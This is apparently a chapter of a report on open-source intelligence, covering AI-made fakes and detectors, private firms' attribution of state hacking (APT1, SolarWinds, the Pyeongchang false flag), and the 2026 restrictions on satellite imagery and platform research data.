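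Many fakes are made without AI. PolitiFact traced footage in a March 2026 post to a 2015 explosion in Tianjin, China. In October, Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of 'US strikes on Iran'* (2026) found that a video combined fake clips with footage from Lebanon and Gaza. Searching for earlier copies of an image, which fact-checkers did long before generative AI, still catches such fakes.

Doubting everything makes genuine evidence easy to dismiss. On 28 February 2026, American strikes hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iran's foreign minister later posted a photograph of the children's graves, which some opposition accounts called AI-generated, but the photograph was real (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*).

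The same trade-off applies to detection tools. *Dissecting Agentic Forensics* (2026) tested AI agents that combine several specialist detectors. The agents caught nearly all manipulated images and differed mainly in how often they wrongly flagged real ones. DW receives about 140,000 agency images a day, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of genuine images would produce around 1,400 false alarms daily.

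*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which 32 US intelligence analysts tried to tell real pictures from AI-made ones. They judged 72 per cent correctly, and half an hour of training raised this by 9 percentage points, mainly because they rejected fewer real pictures. Image generators have improved since then, and the flaws that the trainer pointed out, such as odd hands and garbled text, are becoming rarer.

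### Does AI favour small teams or large agencies?

The targets of open-source work can use the same tools. An army can run its own photographs through a geolocation model before publishing them and crop out whatever reveals the location. It can also test camouflage against a published detector. In the tile example, camouflage that cut the detector's sensitivity from 95 to 50 per cent would hide nine more sites, but the number of flags would barely change, so the analyst would have no obvious sign that anything was wrong. Palmieri and colleagues add that attackers can plant false reports in the databases that AI systems use to link cyber threats. None of the systems they reviewed had been tested against such attacks. A government can also use geolocation to find people who film its soldiers, so publishing the videos may endanger those who filmed them.

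AI could also make analysts less independent of one another. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that generative AI may push analysts towards the most common interpretation. If an agency and its outside critics put the same question to the same model, they may both repeat its mistake. Outside groups can reduce this risk by using a different model.

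Machine learning helps small teams most where labour was the obstacle. A group of five researchers could not pay people to spend 8,300 hours looking at tiles, as an agency always could. The computing need not be expensive, since the Missouri team trained its network in 15 hours on consumer graphics cards. But the team depended on a satellite company's foundation for access to the images.

Intelligence agencies keep their advantage over outside analysts where data is the obstacle. Israeli satellites photographed Iran more than 50,000 times during the war, well over 1,000 times a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel took 50,000 satellite photos of Iran in Operation Roaring Lion*. No small group could buy coverage like that, and frequent images make change detection much more useful. Agencies can also train detectors on secret sites that spies have already identified. When a suspicious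 picture appears, agencies can check it against their own images, while outsiders depend on a company being willing to sell them one.

AI probably helps outsiders more with finding things and agencies more with confirming them. The agencies' slow adoption of AI may narrow their lead for a while, but better software will not give outsiders the images they lack.

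## How well do private security firms attribute state hacking?

Attribution means identifying who carried out a cyberattack, and private firms have been publishing attributions to foreign states for well over a decade. The evidence is usually on the victim's computers, unlike photographs of missile silos, which anyone with enough money can buy. The companies that protect those computers often see the evidence before any government does.

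### What the firms can see

Security firms get their evidence mainly from software they sell, which reports suspicious behaviour on customers' machines, and from investigating break-ins for customers. Kevin Mandia founded one such firm, Mandiant, in 2004 and later ran FireEye, which bought it. Mandia told Congress in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021) that FireEye was responding to more than 150 break-ins at the time. The company also kept a catalogue of traces from 17 years of investigations, so its staff could compare a new break-in with thousands of old ones.

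Governments see less of private networks than security firms do, and hackers can exploit the legal boundaries between agencies. Palo Alto Networks, another American security firm, describes a spying group that rents servers in the United States, Britain and Singapore. The firm thinks this helps the group partly because several agencies working under different laws and priorities have to cooperate to investigate it. But governments can intercept foreign communications, recruit agents and order companies to hand over records.

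The firms' evidence is much less open than satellite images. It comes largely from customers' networks, and outsiders see only what the firms choose to publish.

### From a break-in to a name

Investigators start with the traces that hackers leave, such as malicious programs, deceptive emails and the internet addresses of the computers they used. The address the victim sees is rarely the hacker's own, because hackers usually work through "hop points", which are often computers they have broken into elsewhere. An attack from Shanghai may therefore seem to come from Ohio.

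The next step is to work out which break-ins were carried out by the same group. Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) compares this to recognising the same burglar at several crime scenes. A free hacking tool is weak evidence because many groups use it, but a custom program that no other group seems to have is much stronger evidence.

How strongly a tool points to one hacking group depends on how much more often that group uses it than others do, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 groups are equally likely to have carried out a break-in, so each starts with a 5 per cent chance. One group uses a certain free tool in 60 per cent of its break-ins, and the others use it in 40 per cent. Finding that tool raises the chance that this group is responsible to only 7 per cent. If investigators instead find a custom program that turns up in 30 per cent of the group's break-ins and 0.1 per cent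 of everyone else's, the chance rises to 94 per cent. But if other hackers have obtained copies and use the program in 3 per cent of their break-ins, the chance is only 34 per cent.

Firms give a cluster of related break-ins a label, often long before they know who is behind them. Mandiant called one cluster APT1 (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat"). The Council on Foreign Relations' *PLA Unit 61398* lists six other names for the same group, including Comment Crew and Comment Panda. Firms see different break-ins because they have different customers, so one firm's cluster may be only part of another's or may mix two groups together. Separate names keep one firm from automatically adopting another's mistakes, but they also make it hard for readers to tell whether two reports are about the same hackers.

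Investigators then look for clues to the hackers' location and employer. Working hours suggest a time zone, but China shares its time zone with Singapore, Taiwan and Western Australia. Language settings can narrow the list. The choice of targets suggests who would want the stolen information, though several governments may want the same thing. The hackers' mistakes are often the most revealing clues. Palo Alto Networks notes that a group's chain of relays sometimes collapses, and the hackers then connect directly from their own network.

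Analysts usually rate their confidence in a conclusion as low, moderate or high. These ratings are judgments about the evidence, and no firm publishes a record of how often its high-confidence attributions prove right. A firm may also be very confident that one group carried out ten break-ins but much less sure that a government employs it, so readers need to check which claim a rating applies to.

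### Mandiant and Unit 61398

In 2010 Mandiant wrote that the Chinese government might authorise hacking, but that there was no way to determine how far it was involved. By February 2013 the firm had changed its mind and accused the Chinese army's Unit 61398 of stealing hundreds of terabytes of data from at least 141 organisations since 2006.

Over two years, Mandiant watched the hackers log in to hop points 1,905 times using remote-control software. The logins came from 832 internet addresses, of which 817 were Chinese, including 790 on networks in Shanghai. In 97 per cent of the sessions, the hacker's keyboard was set up for the simplified characters used in mainland China.

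Some of the hackers had also been careless. China's censors block Facebook and Twitter, so hackers who wanted to use those sites found it easiest to log in from the same foreign computers they used for attacks. One hacker, known as UglyGorilla, had asked on a Chinese military website in January 2004 whether China had "cyber troops". That October he used the same email address to register a web domain that the group used for years. He signed one of his malicious programs, and on another website he gave his real name as Wang Dong.

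Two of the group's four main networks served Pudong, the Shanghai district where Unit 61398 had its headquarters. Mandiant found public documents showing that the unit required its staff to know English and be trained in computer security. Of the 141 victims, 87 per cent were headquartered in countries where English is the native language.

This was strong evidence that the hackers were in Shanghai, but only circumstantial evidence that they worked for the unit. Mandiant considered it possible but unlikely that a secret, well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers was doing similar work just outside the unit's gates. It saw no other alternative explanation.

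In May 2014 a grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five officers of Unit 61398, including Wang Dong, for hacking five companies and a trade union. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, these were the first such charges against state hackers. The indictment (U.S. District Court, 2014) includes evidence that Mandiant had not published. At one company that directs web traffic, the hackers switched their domains on when business hours began in Shanghai and off at lunchtime, in the evening and at weekends.

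The indictment adds evidence for Mandiant's conclusion, but no trial has tested its accusations, and the two investigations overlap. Several of the domains in the indictment also appear in Mandiant's report, which came out over a year earlier, so prosecutors could have drawn on it.

American officials had known about the group for years. Leaked diplomatic cables from 2008 refer to it by a US government code name, Byzantine Candor. Mandiant's main contribution was therefore to publish information about the group, including more than 3,000 technical details that other companies could use to look for the hackers on their own networks. The firm accepted that the hackers would change their methods in response, and it expected reprisals from China.

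### FireEye and SolarWinds

The discovery of the SolarWinds breach is the best evidence that a private firm can notice what a government has missed. SolarWinds made Orion, a program that many large organisations use to manage their networks. In October 2019 hackers inserted harmless code into Orion to test whether it would reach customers. From March 2020 they put a backdoor in Orion's official updates, which up to 18,000 customers downloaded. The hackers went on to spy on far fewer organisations, about 100 companies and nine US government agencies according to CyberScoop.

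In late November 2020 FireEye's security staff followed up an alert that a second phone had been registered to receive an employee's login codes. People often register a phone when they buy a new one, but this employee had not registered it. More than 100 FireEye staff investigated until their only remaining lead was a SolarWinds server. They took its software apart and found malicious code. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published instructions for detecting the code the next day.

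At the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2021), Senator Mark Warner said that the government's multibillion-dollar cybersecurity effort had not detected the hack, and asked whether the country would still not know about it if FireEye had not come forward. The company had no legal duty to disclose it.

Others had seen signs of the hack months earlier. *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (Schneier, 2023) quotes a Wired investigation that found the Justice Department had noticed odd traffic in late May 2020 from a server running Orion. The department called in Mandiant, which FireEye already owned, and Microsoft, but the scale of the breach was not apparent. In October, Palo Alto Networks blocked an attack through its own Orion server. It told SolarWinds, but thought the incident was isolated.

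The signals in 2020 were scattered, as they had been before Pearl Harbor, but private companies held some of them, and companies have their own reasons for not disclosing what they know. Mandia told Congress that victims fear lawsuits, bad publicity and a falling share price. He proposed a confidential reporting system like the one that lets American pilots report safety problems without being punished. FireEye itself took several months to spot the intruders in its network, according to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*.

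FireEye, which found the break-in, was more cautious about naming the culprit. In December 2020 it said that the hackers' discipline and techniques pointed to a state, but did not say which. In January 2021 the US government said that Russia was "likely" responsible. Warner called that wording an "outrageous effort to underestimate" Russian activity, The Record reports. In April the White House formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

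### A false trail at the Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, as the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics began in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a destructive program spread through the organisers' computers. It disrupted the Wi-Fi and took down the official website, so some spectators could not print their tickets. Staff restored the systems by the next morning.

Security firms soon found clues pointing to three countries. Parts of the program resembled the work of Lazarus, a North Korean group, while others resembled Chinese tools or earlier Russian attacks. The most striking clue was a "Rich header", a hidden record that Microsoft's programming software leaves in a file to show which tools built it. The header in one file exactly matched the one in a Lazarus program.

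Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, compared the header with the rest of the file. The header indicated programming tools from the 1990s, but the code must have been written with much newer ones. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program, presumably to incriminate North Korea. Kaspersky published these findings in March 2018 without accusing any government.

Michael Matonis, a researcher at FireEye, focused less on the destructive program than on a booby-trapped document that the hackers had sent to people connected with the games. He looked for similar documents and traced the servers behind them. One web domain led back to hackers who had targeted American election officials in 2016, an operation that American prosecutors later blamed on the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

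The US government seems to have identified the attacker sooner. By late February 2018, American officials had told The Washington Post anonymously that the GRU was responsible and had tried to make the attack look North Korean. Prosecutors first brought charges in October 2020, accusing six GRU officers of this and other attacks.

The forgery shows a weakness in the usual reasoning about rare clues. In the invented example, a custom program was strong evidence because other groups hardly ever used it, but a forger will want to plant whatever investigators find most convincing. Copying a header is far easier than faking years of connections between servers. A forger who wanted to frame Unit 61398 would have needed to log in from Shanghai for years and keep Chinese office hours. Mandiant's main finding is therefore better supported than any conclusion drawn from a single file.

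### Which attacks the firms report

The best-known study of what security firms leave out of their public reports is *A tale of two cybers*, by Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020). They collected 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, 629 from security firms and 71 from independent research centres, and counted how many discussed attacks on civil society, which includes activists, journalists and campaign groups.

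| Security firms' reports | Number | Share of 629 |
|---|---|---|
| Mention an attack on civil society | 82 | 13% |
| Make it the main subject | 22 | 3% |
| Track the use of commercial spyware | 8 | 1% |

Maschmeyer and colleagues argue that this happens because the reports are largely advertising. Firms give them away to attract customers for private reports and protection services. A report on an unusual attack against a government or bank impresses organisations that can afford those services. Campaign groups usually can't afford them, and hackers can often get into their computers with simple tricks that are dull to read about.

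The figures do not prove bias, because nobody knows what share of all attacks is aimed at civil society. Reports on one Russian group, APT28, are stronger evidence. The security firm SecureWorks found that 36 per cent of the targets in one of the group's campaigns belonged to civil society, and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found 21 per cent in another. Yet only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, although the two campaigns may not be typical of the group's activity.

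The reports also concentrated on America's rivals. Of the 40 campaigns against civil society that firms attributed to a state, they attributed 35 to China, Russia or Iran. The independent centres attributed six campaigns to those three countries and 11 to others, including Mexico, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Most security firms are based in North America, so their focus could reflect loyalty to their own side. It could also reflect what their customers worry about, or which states attack those customers.

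Scholars and officials who rely on the firms' reports will tend to prepare for the attacks described in them. Maschmeyer and colleagues think this helps explain why Russia's interference in the 2016 American election surprised so many experts, who had been worrying about power stations and stolen secrets. The explanation is plausible but hard to test, since the interference also surprised many government agencies, which had their own sources.

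One industry response is that firms cannot cover everything. In Cybersecurity Dive, the security executive Lenny Zeltser suggests that taxpayer-funded bodies should cover the rest if society thinks it matters. That would help with attacks by foreign rivals, but it would be a poor solution when the government itself, or one of its allies, is spying on activists.

### Citizen Lab

Citizen Lab investigates attacks on people who cannot pay for protection. In 2009 it helped start the practice of public reporting by tracing the hacking of Tibet's government in exile to a spying network that reached 103 countries. Commercial firms adopted its methods but mostly wrote about other victims.

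On 1 October 2018 Citizen Lab revealed that someone had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada, with Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. Citizen Lab had high confidence that the operator was linked to the Saudi government. The next day Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul. He and Abdulaziz had been planning a campaign against the Saudi crown prince and had discussed it on the infected phone.

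Citizen Lab found the infection because it was already studying how governments used Pegasus against their critics. A commercial firm would have had little reason to look, since Abdulaziz was not a customer.

The lab is also biased, because it chooses cases that involve civil society. Its reports are no more representative of all hacking than the firms' are. It is also far smaller than the big security companies and can investigate only a fraction of the cases. Ronald Deibert, who founded the lab, co-wrote the study of commercial bias and has an interest in showing that firms neglect hacking of civil society. The study's counts are easy to check, though, because every report it covers is public.

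### When firms avoid naming a government

A firm can know who is responsible for an attack and still choose not to name them. In February 2026 Palo Alto Networks reported that a spy group had broken into government bodies and critical infrastructure in 37 countries, but described it only as a "state-aligned group that operates out of Asia". Axios pointed out in *Hackers breach 37 countries in ongoing espionage campaign* (2026) that the company had accused no government, although the targets resembled those of past Chinese attacks.

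A week later, Reuters reported that a draft had linked the hackers to Beijing (via Claims Journal, 2026). Two people familiar with the matter said executives had ordered the change because they feared retaliation against the company's clients or its staff in China, where it had at least five offices. In January, Chinese authorities had banned software from about 15 American and Israeli security firms, including Palo Alto Networks. The company called any link between the ban and its wording "speculative and false". It had named China in other cases as recently as September 2025.

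The published report still contained most of the clues. It said that the hackers kept to a time zone that includes China and sometimes connected directly from a network numbered AS9808. The company described the network's owner only as an internet provider in the group's region, but public registers show that it is China Mobile. A specialist could therefore identify China as the likely source, while a minister or newspaper reader would learn only that the spies were somewhere in Asia, which was the claim the report made with "high confidence".

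Tom Hegel of SentinelOne, a competitor, partly made up for the omission by telling Reuters that the activity fitted a pattern of global campaigns linked to China. If Palo Alto Networks softened its wording to avoid trouble, the benefit was brief. Xinhua's *China's cybersecurity regulator conducts review of Palo Alto Networks products* (2026) reports that China opened a national security review of the company's products in August.

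The Strategist's *If we can't name China's cyberattacks, we lose trust in ourselves* argues that Western firms should put the national interest before their business in China. They might then accuse Beijing more often, but they would be less useful for exposing attacks by Western governments and their allies.

Firms also have reason to fear their own governments, which are often large customers. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend security clearances held by people at SentinelOne, which employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election. The order had nothing to do with attribution, but it showed that a security firm might lose clearances if it offends the US government.

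### Does this support Zegart's argument?

The SolarWinds case supports Zegart's view that outsiders are often better and faster than the agencies at detection, since a company found a major foreign spying operation inside the government's own networks. The Mandiant case supports her on sharing, because the firm published what officials had kept secret. The evidence is weaker on naming the culprit, because American officials seem to have known about both Unit 61398 and the Olympic attack before the firms published.

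None of these firms predicted an attack. The hackers had been stealing data from Mandiant's clients for years and had been inside FireEye for months. But the firms can shorten the time between a break-in and its discovery, and give other possible victims the details they need to check their own networks. These details came too late for the first victims, but possibly in time for others. Erik Dahl thinks governments lack this kind of specific, tactical information before a surprise.

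Security firms add to what intelligence agencies know mainly by seeing private networks that the agencies do not. They add less when both are watching the same few rival countries. Both could miss an attack by a friendly government on an activist too poor to hire a firm, and Citizen Lab is one of the few organisations likely to look for it.

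## Who can cut off the data that outside monitors use?

Security firms collect evidence from their own customers' networks, but most people who analyse satellite images depend on somebody else's satellites. Planet Labs, based in San Francisco, has more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the Earth's land every day, which no other company can match. Both of the outside teams that found China's new missile silos used its images. During the 2026 war with Iran, Planet delayed its images of the Middle East and then stopped releasing most of them.

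### What the early images revealed

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. On 2 March CNN published images of a smoking operations centre at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the strike or the full death toll. The next day the New York Times published a first survey of damage to American bases around the Gulf. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) notes that much of the imagery behind such reports came from Planet.

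Planet's images also helped show who bombed a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed about 175 people, most of them children, on the first day of the war. Outside journalists could not reach the site. CBS News compared Planet images from before and after the strike. They showed destroyed buildings in what appeared to be a neighbouring military compound and a hole in the roof of another building. Several news organisations concluded that a precision weapon had hit the school.

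The satellite images could not show who had fired the missile, so investigators turned to videos. Bellingcat compared one from Minab with footage of an American Tomahawk flying over Tehran. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. President Trump denied American involvement, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said, "Open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen." But GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) notes that many news organisations later reported that a US military investigation had found the United States responsible. Hegseth was still telling Congress in the spring that the inquiry was open.

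### From a four-day delay to an indefinite hold

Planet's customers normally get new images within hours. On 6 March the company said it would hold back pictures of the Gulf states for 96 hours, AFP's *Leading satellite firm to hold back Gulf state images* (2026) reported. A few days later it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases. Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026) dates the notice to 9 March, though other reports put it a day or two later. Planet consulted experts inside and outside government but insisted that the decision was its own, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

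On 4 April Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite companies to withhold images of the region voluntarily and indefinitely. Shakil (2026) reported in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* that the hold covered pictures taken since 9 March and that Planet expected it to last until the war ended. The company would release individual images for urgent needs or in the public interest. Investigators could still request a picture of a particular building but no longer browse the region for something unexpected.

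A ceasefire began four days later and lasted until early July, according to Ars Technica's *European Union grants US request to restrict satellite images of Iran War* (2026). The hold stayed in place for most or all of the ceasefire.

Vantor, the other large American supplier, limited who could order new images or buy old ones of places where American and allied forces were operating, and it has never given news outlets pictures of those forces. It said these were long-standing company policies. It also said the government had not contacted it, which is hard to reconcile with Planet's statement that Washington had asked every supplier. Vantor did release some sharp images early in the war, mostly of damage to Iranian sites.

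It is unclear when Planet's images became available again. On 5 July SatNews reported that Planet had quietly lifted its restrictions, but it named no source and gave no terms. Later reports suggest that only some of the images came back:

- Middle East Eye's *US satellite imagery restrictions leave journalists in the dark* (2026) was still describing a lack of images in late August.
- In October Apollo Mapping's *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* told the reseller's customers that zones where it could not deliver sharp images had existed during the previous six months, and had shrunk significantly in recent weeks.
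- Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) summarises a New York Times opinion piece from November by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs, who wrote that Planet had partially restored access.

The restrictions also covered places far from any fighting with Iran. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported at the end of November that they affected Gaza and southern Lebanon, where people use satellite images to assess harm to civilians.

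### Did security require a blackout?

Planet said it wanted to stop adversaries from using its images to attack allied forces and civilians. This is a real danger in principle, since a fresh image can show where aircraft are parked or whether a missile hit its target. However, Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company. Iran had other sources, including a Chinese-built satellite it acquired in 2024, and several news outlets reported that it was getting images from China and targeting data from Russia.

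Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepted the case for a delay but argued that two weeks was enough to solve the targeting problem. He suspected that the indefinite hold had more to do with embarrassing discoveries. His argument is strongest for ships, aircraft and troops, which will probably have moved within two weeks. A radar station doesn't move, so Iran might still use an old picture to judge whether it needed to strike again. But Iran was publishing its own satellite images of damaged American bases, so the hold kept little from Iran about those bases.

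Bill Greer, who used to work for Vantor's predecessor, Maxar, also thinks the government wanted to limit what Americans could see. He has an interest in saying so, because he co-founded a nonprofit that hopes to launch a satellite for journalists and aid workers. Planet's first delay came days after news organisations published pictures of damaged American bases. That timing fits a wish to avoid embarrassment, but it also fits a sincere effort to protect troops, because such pictures could show Iran what it had hit. The Pentagon and the National Reconnaissance Office declined to explain.

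Delays matter most to journalists while both sides are still disputing what happened, a period that Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, puts at 24 to 72 hours after a strike. An indefinite hold can also destroy the value of an archive. Koettl, in *What U.S. Restrictions on Satellite Imagery Mean for Iran Reporting*, recalls how the New York Times used images to rebut Russia's claim that civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha had died after Russian soldiers left. Investigators can still do that with images that arrive two weeks late, but an indefinite hold would prevent it.

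### Working without Planet

Investigators turned first to Copernicus, the European Union's public Earth-observation programme. Its Sentinel-1 satellites use radar and its Sentinel-2 satellites take ordinary pictures. Bellingcat used a tool that compares Sentinel-1 radar echoes to map likely damage across Iran and the Gulf. Reuters used Sentinel images to identify a suspected oil spill near Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal. Others bought sharper pictures from resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany, or from the European company Airbus, which charges in the low hundreds of dollars per image.

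These substitutes worked better for checking a known place than for finding a new one. Covering China's Yumen silo field once takes at least 24 high-resolution images, which would cost $7,200 at $300 each. Daily coverage for a month would cost $216,000. European companies also lacked the near-real-time service of the larger American ones, as ISS Tracker's *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap* (2026) notes. The free images are much less sharp. Sentinel-2's pixels are 10 metres wide at best. Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, describes a tool that monitors destruction in Gaza by combining European images with sharper American ones. Without the American images, its users find it harder to tell what kind of building was destroyed and what weapon hit it.

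The Washington Post made the most ambitious attempt to work around the blackout. Iranian media had published satellite images of what they said was damage to American bases. According to Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, four Post reporters located 128 of these and compared 109 with Sentinel-2 images. They also laid the Iranian images over the latest high-resolution images they could get from Planet. In May they reported that Iran had damaged or destroyed 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than the public knew about.

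The comparison was a good defence against forgery, because a faked crater would not appear in a European picture of the same place. It was weaker against selective evidence, since Iran had good reason to publish its hits and leave out its misses. The images are therefore weak evidence of how accurate its attacks were. The count may also be too low, because the reporters found ten damaged structures in older Planet images that were missing from the pictures Iran published. Evan Hill, one of the four reporters, said that recent Planet images would have allowed a more precise analysis and full confidence that the Iranian pictures were genuine.

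### How a government can stop the pictures

Since 1992, every American company that operates imaging satellites has needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The licence lets the government order the company to stop taking or releasing images, a power called shutter control. The order applies to the satellite company, not to a newspaper, so it largely avoids the constitutional protection that American publishers have against censorship.

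According to Columbia Journalism Review, the government has never formally used this power. In 2020 the government narrowed it, acknowledged that foreign satellites could take many of the same pictures, and promised to apply any restriction to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". An indefinite hold on images of most of the Middle East would be difficult to defend by that standard, but the government didn't have to defend it because Planet agreed to the hold on request.

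Satellite companies have strong commercial reasons to agree to government limits on their images. Рудич (2026), in *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта*, summarises a New York Times investigation that found American defence and intelligence agencies provide as much as 59 per cent of some companies' revenue. The investigation also found blank areas over Cyprus, Crete, Djibouti, South Sudan and an air base in California. Officials have also tried to influence what the companies say. IBTimes UK's *Leaked Space Force Document Reveals Pentagon Guidance to Satellite Firms* describes a document that told them to avoid language implying an assessment of battle damage.

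The government can also buy the pictures. In October 2001 only one commercial satellite, Ikonos, could photograph Afghanistan at a resolution of one metre. On the day American air strikes began, a US mapping agency bought exclusive rights to all Ikonos images of the country taken since 11 September. KeepTrack puts the initial price at just over $1.9 million. This would be much harder now because there are hundreds of satellites in orbit and some of their owners are in China.

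In 2025, when President Trump paused aid and intelligence to Ukraine, the US government temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to a platform for sharing unclassified commercial satellite images. The government had bought the images and controlled access to the platform, so Ukraine lost this source even though the satellites kept working and the companies could still sell to other customers. Ukraine has also restricted images itself. In 2024, it announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit images of its territory because it feared that Russia would use them.

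| Lever | Example | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal shutter control | Never used | The 2020 rules on area and duration |
| Buying exclusive rights | Afghanistan, 2001 | Cost, and the number of rival satellites |
| Informal request to companies | Iran war, 2026 | A company's willingness to refuse its largest customer |
| Ending access to shared images | Ukraine, 2025 | The user's ability to buy its own |
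| Request to a foreign government | Gulf of Oman, 2026 | That government's consent |

The last of these restrictions affected Copernicus, which many investigators had fallen back on. In May 2026 the United States asked the EU to delay Sentinel images of part of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours. The EU agreed in July through the Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026). The decision's coordinates enclose roughly 100,000 square kilometres of sea on the approach to the Strait of Hormuz. Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data* reports that Sentinel-1 images usually appeared within three hours in 2023. The delay therefore matters to anyone tracking ships, though much less to someone documenting a ruined building.

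The Council of the EU's *Corrección de errores de la Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026), published two weeks later, is a single sentence declaring the decision's publication null and void. It does not specify whether the delay itself had ended, so users could not tell from the official record.

Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, calls such limits "business as usual" and thinks the main difference in 2026 was that the public knew about them. Planet and Maxar had both restricted images of Gaza in 2023. The government may soon have more influence, because the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government.

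### Data held by platforms

Social media companies can cut off monitors without any government asking. Meta's CrowdTangle tool showed which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram, and journalists used it to trace rumours and influence campaigns. Meta closed it in August 2024, less than three months before the American presidential election, and offered the Meta Content Library as a replacement. Academics and nonprofit researchers can apply to use the library, but most newsrooms cannot.

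Twitter, now X, used to let academic researchers download up to 10 million posts a month for free. It ended free access in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, and its prices for large-scale data started at about $42,000 a month. Researchers can still read posts one at a time, but to find a network of 5,000 fake accounts they need bulk data to compare what the accounts post and when.

Aircraft and ships are harder to hide because they broadcast their positions by radio, and volunteers with cheap receivers can pick up the signals. Owners of private aircraft can ask the US Federal Aviation Administration to keep their flights off tracking websites that use its data, but websites that rely only on volunteers' receivers can ignore the request. A 2024 law also lets private owners ask the agency to withhold their names from its public records, so an observer may see an aircraft move without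 knowing whose it is.

Ship-tracking data has similar gaps. When a Chinese data-protection law took effect in November 2021, the number of signals that tracking companies received from stations on China's coast fell by about 90 per cent within weeks. Satellites still picked up some of the signals, but less reliably in crowded waters. Crews can also switch off their transmitters or send false positions. When ships smuggling stolen grain did this, Bellingcat used Planet's frequent images to follow them, so the blackout of those images also removed a check on ship-tracking data.

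The EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal right to platform data. It applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and creates two routes:

1. **Public data.** Platforms must give qualifying researchers access to posts and other material that is already public, in real time where technically possible. Researchers at nonprofit groups can qualify as well as academics.
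2. **Internal data.** Since October 2025, researchers at universities and similar organisations have been able to apply for data that the public cannot see, such as how a platform recommends content. A national regulator vets the applicants and then orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets.

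For either route, researchers must disclose their funding, be independent of commercial interests and study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health. A study of Russian interference in a German election would fit easily. A project that used videos to follow Russian troops in Ukraine might not, and a company that sells intelligence would probably not count as independent.

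Enforcement has begun slowly. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access to public data. In preliminary findings, it had already accused Meta and TikTok of making access too burdensome. The Act still has a regulator vet researchers, which is better than letting the company choose its observers, as AI developers largely do when outsiders want to test their models. But vetting takes time, and an investigator looking into a riot or an invasion needs the data the same day.

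### Would other suppliers help?

If dozens of newsrooms, universities and campaign groups all buy their satellite images from Planet, a single email can cut them all off. Adding a second American supplier helps if the first goes bankrupt, but helps less if the US government wants the images withheld. Suppose each of three suppliers is unavailable one year in ten. If their failures are independent, all three will be unavailable in the same year about once in a thousand years. If a single government can stop all three, that could happen as often as once in ten years.

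Foreign companies are the quickest remedy, and they filled some of the gap in 2026. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that after American companies stopped selling images of certain places, Chinese and other competitors soon offered them. But those suppliers answer to their own governments, so a Chinese company is a poor choice for studying Chinese missile silos. In May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying images to Iran, which may prevent American newsrooms from buying from them.

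Governments that buy their own satellites face a milder form of the problem. Kelevitch notes that the United Arab Emirates controls where its new radar satellites are pointed, but that a Finnish company helped make them. He argues that Gulf states have mostly exchanged dependence on Washington for dependence on Finnish export policy, Chinese rockets and Turkish priorities. Depending on several countries still offers some protection, since their governments are unlikely to all object to the same image. An outside group can get the same benefit more cheaply by keeping accounts with suppliers in several countries and testing them before a crisis.

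Public satellite images are free and their archives go back years, so they are the best backup for small groups. The EU's delay shows that they are still subject to political control, and it may not have been the first such restriction. Hunterbrook Media's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* reports apparent restrictions on Sentinel-2 images of that area. The supply of American public images may also become less secure, because the Trump administration has defunded the next mission in NASA's long-running Landsat series and told the agency to study whether private companies could take over the work.

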